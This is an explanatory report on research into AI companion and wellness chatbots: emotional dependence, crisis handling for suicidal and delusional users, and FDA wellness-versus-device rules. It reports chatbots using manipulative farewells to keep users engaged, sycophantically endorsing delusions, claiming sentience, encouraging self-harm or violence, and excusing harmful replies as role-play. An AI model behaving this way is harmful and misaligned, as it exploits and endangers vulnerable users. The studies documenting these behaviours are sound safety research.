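De Freitas and colleagues ran 200 simulated chats on each of six popular apps. In each chat, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a standard goodbye and recorded the app's reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or pleading not to be abandoned. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which lowers the share across all six to 31%. No real customers took part in these chats, although the paper's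 abstract refers to "real farewells".

Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies. It is harder to show that the other five companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users had probably created. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when someone leaves. The companies still decide which characters to promote and what to filter.

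To measure the effect on people, the team had 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant then got one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
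| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper reports that the largest increase was 14 times, although the message averages give nearly 16. Both multiples make the effect sound larger than it was, since participants talked for less than a minute and a half longer. They stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, much as they might with a person. Others were curious or annoyed. The experiment cannot show whether someone attached to a companion for two years would find such a plea harder to resist or have learned to ignore it.

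The most effective reply, the "one more thing" message, also caused the least offence. Only 4% of the people in the sample who received it reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those whose arm Jessie pretended to grab. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about the cruder tactics. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that tracks only session length might count these replies as a success while losing customers because of them.

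### The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, defined as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

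By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the study can't show whether it caused either change. Holidays or the time of year could also have caused them.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and saw less of other people. They also scored higher on problematic use and dependence, and dependence had the strongest link with time spent. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so someone whose month went badly might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

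The evidence on voice and topic is firmer because participants were randomly assigned to them. Voice users scored lower than text users on loneliness and dependence after adjustment for time spent. However, the expressive voice also led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. The advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics freely.

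Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Of the participants, 71.5% had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who spends every evening with a Replika character.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying 4,076 users. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. In a preliminary sample, most signs of emotional use appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, however, assigning people to voice did not make them more dependent than text users, so the difference in ordinary use probably has more to do with who chooses voice and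 what they want to talk about.

### Drifting into emotional support

Shi and colleagues argue that people more often start using AI for emotional support by accident, on a general-purpose assistant, than by deliberately downloading a companion app. Public debate tends to picture a lonely person doing the latter. For example, a man might ask for help with a tense email and mention how angry he is with a colleague. The chatbot is sympathetic, and the next time he is angry he may talk to it about his anger without asking for help with an email.

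Their main evidence comes from the same 981-person trial. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people who discussed personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could choose any topic, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics.

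Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people more willing to do it again. It is weaker evidence that people drift into these conversations unprompted, because the researchers gave the group that changed most a personal question every day. The group that chose its own topics is closer to ordinary life, and its shift away from humans was about half as large.

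A changed preference is also different from emotional dependence, in which reliance on the chatbot is hard to reduce and displaces other support. The preferences of the group with personal topics shifted furthest towards AI, yet this group scored lower on dependence than the free-choice group. Some of its members may have found ChatGPT better at such conversations than they had expected. People's stated preferences may also differ from whom they turn to in a crisis.

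### How many users become attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer put the number of users at about 1.2 million a week. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, obligations or well-being.

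The estimate is rough and now more than a year old. OpenAI acknowledges that when a condition is this rare, even a good classifier can flag more people without it than with it. The clinicians who judged replies to sensitive conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. But a weekly figure misses people who show signs in other weeks, so the number affected over a year is presumably higher.

OpenAI also reported that, after an update, GPT-5 gave about 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance. In one published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and the test, so an outside check would be stronger evidence. Still, the example shows that a developer can train a model to direct users towards other people.

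Nguyen and colleagues report a far higher rate among companion users. They examined 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play. Their taxonomy separates 14 behaviours related to overreliance from 35 kinds of harm, so affection for a chatbot does not automatically count as harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but a harm linked to the chatbot in only 10.5%.

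The first figure sounds more alarming than it is. By far the most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its life as a spy, and companion apps invite people to do this. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any of the 14 behaviours, and five conversations accounted for 61% of those messages. The harms were mostly negative emotions and dependency. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him and was distressed when it responded by asking his name. The logs contain only what people typed, so they would not show that a user had stopped seeing friends unless the user mentioned it.

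The team also tested whether three open models, Gemma, Kimi and GLM, could detect the behaviours automatically. The models met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 in at least one set-up. They failed completely on the other two, users saying they no longer need to talk to other people and users returning compulsively. Those two would probably worry a clinician most, but the logs contained only five examples of one and a single example of the other.

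Performance would be worse in real use, because the test sets contained one positive message for every four negative ones. On such a test set, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages would be correct in about four out of five alerts. But claims that the AI is uniquely able to meet the user's needs appeared only 16 times in 12,726 user messages. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 14 correct alerts and more than 600 false ones. A company could reasonably use such a tool to trigger a gentle suggestion to call a friend, but not to lock someone's account.

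### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer than the trials did. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at follow-up, even after the researchers accounted for their original reasons for using them.

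Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, but the difference was tiny. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start tended to keep using the chatbot, and this continued use was linked to well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which is consistent with the chatbot replacing human company. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so the same pattern could have appeared if users turned to the chatbot after their friends moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and heavy users were less likely than others to return.

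Some people feel they have lost control of their chatbot use. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 Reddit posts from two forums, one about chatbot addiction and one about AI dangers in general. Difficulty with self-control was the most common kind of concern, and many posts described relapse and recovery. Posts from a forum for people who consider themselves addicted can show what the problem is like but not how common it is.

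### Evidence of benefit

Experiments also support the claim that companions relieve loneliness. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They concluded that the conversations can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts or whether users later make less effort with other people, but the result counts against the idea that these conversations are harmful in themselves.

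Daily use of an AI companion does not always become a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The participants had not chosen to use a companion, so people who seek one out because they are lonely might respond differently.

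The strongest clinical result comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Their 2025 trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it or join a waiting list. After four weeks, users' depression symptoms had fallen by 51% on average, significantly more than in the waiting-list group. Comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people on the list know they are not being treated. More importantly for wellness apps, a company that gives a general model a friendly persona and leaves it unsupervised cannot cite this result as evidence that its product works. Therabot's developers trained it on therapy-style conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored its exchanges with patients and could step in.

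Flourish is closer to an ordinary wellness product. In a randomised trial with students, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports gains mainly in positive feelings such as calm. Participants had to use the app twice a week but opened it on 3.5 days a week on average, although this varied widely. The same app produced no manipulative farewells, so people will evidently return to a wellness app even if it doesn't pressure them to stay.

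Most of the benefit of an AI coach may come from thinking a goal through, which people can also do with a written questionnaire. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared an AI coach with a questionnaire that prompted similar reflection and with a control group. After two weeks, people with the AI coach reported more progress towards their goals than the control group (3.45 against 3.02), a modest difference of a third of a standard deviation. The questionnaire group scored 3.34, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

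Other studies of wellness products are less informative. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users of Ash for four weeks. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the app. The study had no control group, and many users would have improved without the app, since people often download one when they feel at their worst. The study did include an unusual and useful check for inflated self-perception, a harm that a sycophantic chatbot might cause. The study of a coaching chatbot in *GROW* (2026) lasted seven days, and the last three were optional.

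Comparable trials of spiritual guide apps are hard to find. Findings about AI companions may not apply to these apps, because a believer may return each morning out of devotion, and a count of daily visits would not distinguish that from dependence.

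## How the products respond to suicidal and delusional users

Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks or months, but a user who is planning suicide may need help within minutes. A crisis protocol is the set of steps a product follows to detect signs of suicide, self-harm or another emergency and direct the user to help. Delusions are harder to handle this way because they can grow over hundreds of messages, none of which looks like an emergency.

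### The steps of a crisis protocol

The software first has to detect signs of suicidal thinking, either with a classifier that scores each message or by training the main model to recognise them. "I want to die" is easy to catch, but a user who writes that her family will soon have one less thing to worry about could mean suicide or a new job. Software also raises false alarms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used Google's Gemini 3 to search the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Researchers then checked every message it had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent.

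The software then has to judge how serious the danger is. Clinicians treat a plan with a method or a time as much more urgent than a wish to be dead. Chatbots seem to be weakest when the risk is intermediate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models handled questions at very high and very low risk appropriately but departed from expert judgement on those in between.

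If the risk seems real, the chatbot should acknowledge the distress, ask about immediate danger and refuse to describe methods. OpenAI also moves some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models it considers safer. Role-play can prevent a safe response, because the model may treat the danger as part of a story. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5, in its written reasoning, frequently justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play. Companion apps are especially vulnerable because role-play is much of what they sell.

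Replies also get worse in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages before a conversation, the share of replies to suicidal users that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade during long use, according to KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. That October OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

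Offering a helpline is the simplest step, but the people most at risk may want it least. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and asked how a chatbot should respond if someone disclosed suicidal thoughts. Participants at higher risk themselves had a weaker preference for crisis resources or a human over further conversation. Most (71.3%) were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden anyone, a worry that a helpline number does little to address. Still, their preferences about a hypothetical case don't show which reply would keep someone safe.

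Some products can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the chat. Parents who have linked a teenager's account can get similar alerts. The feature cannot help someone who has nobody to name, and an hour may be too long for someone who already has the means at hand.

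### Why most alarms would be false

Suicidal planning, like the signs of overreliance in the companion logs, is rare enough that most alerts would be false. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. (Its estimate for emotional attachment happens to be the same percentage.)

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 weekly users and the same rate. Its detector catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both accuracy figures are invented for this example.

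| Weekly users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show signs of suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Do not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags only about 1% of users who are not at risk, but there are 666 such users for every user at risk. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14%. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users are at risk is also rough, and if the true rate were half as high, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

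Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it does little damage. A message to a relative reveals something private, and the relative may be the reason for the distress. A police visit can frighten the user or end in involuntary hospitalisation. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they had used AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. One respondent worried that being hospitalised would leave their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, without care. If people with such fears learn that a chatbot might call the police, they may stop telling it anything.

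Automatic alerts to police would be very hard to justify at this level of accuracy. Human review can remove many false alarms, but it is difficult at scale. With ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the assumed detector would produce about 9 million flags a week. Trusted Contact covers only people who sign up, and OpenAI probably sets a much stricter threshold, which would miss more of the people in danger.

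### Tests with simulated suicidal users

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps and general-purpose assistants in the same simulated crises. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. A language model played six simulated users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or had a plan. Each conversation ran for 20 turns on the public version of the product. The team collected 960 conversations between May and July 2026, 120 with each product or character.

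OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or giving methods, and seven protective ones. It could mark a single reply for several harmful behaviours.

| Product tested | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
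| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps responded worse when users were in more danger. Replika averaged 6.0 harmful marks per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide and 18.0 when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Even Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful mark in 46.7% of conversations.

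A product can recognise a crisis and still reply harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but reached five harmful marks about as often as the companion apps did. A regulator that checks only whether a product detects suicidal messages would miss this failure. The companion apps referred users to crisis help far less often than the general-purpose assistants did (5.4% against 82.9%).

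The exact percentages should be read with caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but GPT-5.4 alone scored the conversations, and it comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. Two of the experts rejected the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps once the user had a plan. Liao and colleagues revised the scoring guide in response. Simulated users can also drift out of character. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) addresses this in its Replika tests by using software to check each simulated message before sending it. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude Sonnet 5 and Replika.

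Liao and colleagues did not test any wellness apps. Character.AI's "Therapist" did worst, but a role-play character's results are poor evidence of how a purpose-built app such as Ash would respond. Clinical trials tend to exclude people at acute risk, so they don't show how wellness apps respond to these users either.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its models can improve quickly. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians judged that the October version gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

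### How agreement strengthens a delusion

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. When someone announces an implausible discovery, friends usually express doubt, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees. The user may then take its agreement as evidence that the discovery is real.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has overturned modern physics. A chatbot gives him five separate arguments in favour, each of which he considers twice as likely to exist if he is right as if he is wrong. His odds of being right rise in his mind from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. But if the chatbot would have produced five arguments for any theory, these five are not evidence for his. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model of this process to conclude that even a perfectly rational user can become delusional.

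The man's growing confidence also affects the model's replies. It becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next reply, so the replies grow more confident too. In a simulated conversation in *AI Psychosis* (2026), GPT-5 first suggested that a user's visions might be an "inner truth", and later that they sounded more like memory than fantasy. By the 17th turn it called them "deeply, unmistakably real". The escalation weakened when the researchers gave the model a score for how delusional the user's latest message seemed.

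Real conversations show the same pattern. The 19 people studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When a user expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in either 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). The logs are evidence of how such episodes unfold, but they can't be used to estimate how common the episodes are because many participants came from a support group.

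### When the user or the chatbot becomes divine

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main themes in reported cases: spiritual or messianic beliefs, belief that the AI is conscious or even god-like, and the conviction that the chatbot returns the user's love. One man in the chat logs tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from different religions.

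These episodes often start with an ordinary task. Miles Klee, a *Rolling Stone* reporter, told KQED about a man who first used a chatbot to write messages to his wife, then began asking it philosophical questions. Within weeks he believed he was a chosen one who could save the universe. In another case, a man became convinced that an approaching storm was the apocalypse, drove into it and disappeared.

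Questions about the chatbot's own nature carry a particular risk. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models tend to drift away from their normal assistant character when users press them about consciousness. In one example, a small Qwen model gave hedged answers at first, but began to support the user's theory of AI sentience after he kept insisting that he could feel something more. Its answers were more measured when the researchers limited how far its internal activity could move from the assistant character.

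The cases Klee describes involve general-purpose chatbots. Makers of religious apps say their products have stronger safeguards, but an app whose character introduces itself as Jesus already supplies part of the delusion. Its crisis protocol also has to distinguish illness from faith. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual does not class beliefs that are normal in a person's culture as delusions, so a user who says God answered her prayer needs no intervention, but one who has stopped sleeping because she believes God has chosen her to prevent a war may need it urgently.

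### Whether newer models handle delusions better

Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had newer models write the replies. Delusional content, such as endorsing an impossible belief, appeared in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. The older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate than GPT-4o, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 affirmed a personal bond in 27.0% of its replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Because the researchers chose harmful excerpts, these rates are much higher than in everyday use.

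*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) focused mainly on how soon models recognise signs of psychosis. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man who gradually becomes psychotic. Three Claude 4.5 models began treating his messages as possible symptoms within six days and repeatedly advised him to step away from the chatbot. The two GPT-5.1 versions recognised possible symptoms on days 7 and 14 but never advised him to step away. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem.

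Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 premature because the man had reported only mild oddities by then. A real user might have felt dismissed and switched to a more agreeable chatbot. The script could not show this because the man's messages stayed the same whatever the models replied.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic or only shape an episode that was already developing. The available counts aren't enough to show which view is right. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. A review of psychiatric case notes, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, found 38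 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful.

The case that chatbots helped cause these illnesses rests on the symptoms and on some of these people having had no earlier diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues note that most reported cases involve delusions, with little of the hallucination or disordered speech typical of established psychotic disorders. People have long had delusions about technology, including a schizophrenic patient's "influencing machine" described in 1919, but unlike that machine, a chatbot can reply and add details to the delusion.

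Sceptics reply that existing diagnoses can record chatbot use as a trigger or as something that prolongs an illness. They add that many people today will be using a chatbot when a first episode begins. Ten-hour sessions with ChatGPT could also be an early symptom of mania, since someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and feel full of important ideas.

The evidence that chatbots worsen existing illness is stronger than the evidence that they cause it in people who were well. Models endorse and elaborate on delusions in simulations, and they do the same with real people in the chat logs. Neither source can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Whether the chatbot caused the illness matters less for a safety rule than for a diagnosis, because worsening an existing episode is also harmful. Researchers could check which came first by comparing the dates of patients'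 first symptoms with their chatbot use, but the companies hold most of the necessary records.

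## The line between a wellness product and a medical device

The FDA can require a company to show that a medical device is safe and effective before selling it, and to report injuries afterwards. It has no such power over other software, so the maker of a self-help chatbot has a strong reason to keep its product out of the device category. In both the United States and the European Union, whether software falls into that category depends mainly on the purpose its maker gives it.

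### How US law defines a device

FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) sets out the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, to prevent, relieve, treat or cure a disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. This purpose is called the product's intended use.

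In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. The exclusion sets no limit on risk, so a chatbot that really has only a lifestyle purpose seems to be beyond the FDA's device powers even if it harms people.

Companies can also rely on the enforcement policy in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency revised that January. Under this policy, the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk general wellness products are devices, or to enforce the device rules if they are. The FDA can withdraw the policy, but only Congress can repeal the exclusion. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm note, points out that the exclusion applies only to software, so physical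 products with the same purpose depend on the policy.

Some software may depend on it too. The guidance classes an app that plays music to "manage stress" as not a device. It also accepts as a wellness product an app that reminds people to stay out of strong sun to reduce their risk of skin cancer, but it does not say that this app is not a device. The FDA has not reviewed either product, and the guidance warns that wellness status is not evidence of safety or effectiveness.

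### One chatbot with three slogans

The guidance lists a few questions for deciding whether the policy covers a product. The first is whether the product makes only general health claims, with no reference to a disease. If it does mention a disease, the claim must link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition, using set wording that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. Either way, the product must also be low risk, which means it cannot be invasive or implanted, or use technology that might endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

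Suppose a company sells the same chatbot under three different slogans.

| Slogan | Reference to a disease | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Build better habits" | None | Wellness product, if low risk |
| "Feel less anxious" | Depends on whether "anxious" means a mood or a disorder | Uncertain |
| "Treats anxiety disorder" | Names a disorder and promises to treat it | Medical device |

The claim "treats anxiety disorder" clearly falls outside the policy, because the guidance lists almost the same words as an example of an excluded claim. "Feel less anxious" is harder to classify, because the guidance accepts claims about relaxation and stress but does not mention ordinary anxious feelings. Most buyers would probably take the slogan as a promise of relaxation, but beside a picture of someone having a panic attack, it would look more like a promise to relieve a symptom.

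A cautious company could model its claims on the guidance's example of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety". But such claims are acceptable only where experts generally agree that the lifestyle choice matters for the condition, and evidence about sleep and exercise doesn't establish that talking to a chatbot helps with anxiety.

Earkick made this kind of change when it switched from "AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Device law creates an odd incentive, because a company that runs a trial and uses the result to advertise its product as a treatment has to go through FDA review, while a competitor with no evidence can avoid review by making weaker claims.

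### What the January 2026 guidance left unclear

The FDA's revised general wellness guidance is mainly about wearables and does not mention AI or chatbots. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA kept its two-part test of purpose and risk, but expressly allowed non-invasive products to estimate measurements such as blood pressure for wellness purposes.

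The FDA's revision adds a list of features that disqualify a product. One is a claim to be "medical or clinical grade", which would disqualify the chatbots that advertised "clinical-grade mental health support" in 2025. Another is any reference to a specific disease in the product's advertising, user interface or functionality. This second rule is hard to apply to software that writes new text in every conversation. If a user asks about her bipolar disorder and the chatbot answers, its interface has referred to a specific disease. Read literally, the rule would disqualify almost every open-ended chatbot, along with the FDA's own example of an app for living well with anxiety. The list follows a passage about sensors, so the agency may have meant it only for them, but it did not write that limit into the text. Covington warns that the revision introduces "a few ambiguities that may be challenging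 to implement in practice".

A crisis protocol could also count against an app, since the list disqualifies products with prompts that recommend "specific clinical action". Telling a suicidal user to go to an emergency department arguably does that. The guidance does allow a notice that seeing a professional may be helpful, but that provision is meant for readings outside a normal range. The FDA is unlikely to penalise an app for showing a helpline number. Still, a company's lawyers could cite the text as a reason to make crisis messages vaguer, which would be bad for users.

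It is also unclear whether a chatbot is low risk. The guidance's examples of risky products are physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and implants. But its question about whether a product's technology may endanger people is broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, as companion apps did in simulated crises. The FDA has not said whether it interprets the question that way.

### What the advisory committee said

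On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools, according to the approved minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), so the committee's formal questions did not cover the general-purpose assistants that most people use for emotional support.

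FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a discussion centred on a hypothetical case in which a doctor prescribes a therapy chatbot to an adult with major depression who has refused to see a therapist. Members thought such a product could give people earlier access to care, especially in rural areas. They worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice or encourage overuse. They also wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than the waiting list used in the Therabot trial.

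The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription. Members would consider this for people already diagnosed with depression, but only if it was mild. They saw much greater risk in a chatbot that also made the diagnosis, because current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thinking. A version that diagnosed and treated several conditions worried them most. They were also strongly uncomfortable with non-prescription use by anyone aged 21 or under.

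Members called for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness and warned about "scope creep", in which a product drifts from its intended use. Chatbots are especially prone to this because a user can go from asking for sleep tips to talking about suicide in a single message.

### What the FDA has authorised

UpDoc, which helps people with diabetes, received FDA clearance in December 2025. Its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared software with a patient-facing large language model. The company announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026).

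UpDoc is available only on prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses and the rules for adjusting them. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the software works out the dose from the doctor's settings. The law firm Steptoe notes that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm determines the dose. This separation would be hard to copy in a therapy chatbot because the conversation is the treatment.

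The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no clinical studies, although the company tested whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. That may explain why a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI.

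No generative AI product for a mental health condition has received authorisation. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found none among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in late September. Moen's tracker is on a wellness app's website, but its finding matches the health department's statement. The FDA has cleared other psychiatric software. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but Motivista is not conversational AI, and patients use it alongside a clinician's care.

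Some patients can nevertheless receive AI therapy under FDA supervision. The agency's TEMPO pilot exempts selected digital devices from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Devices in the pilot must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, so a stand-alone self-help app would not qualify.

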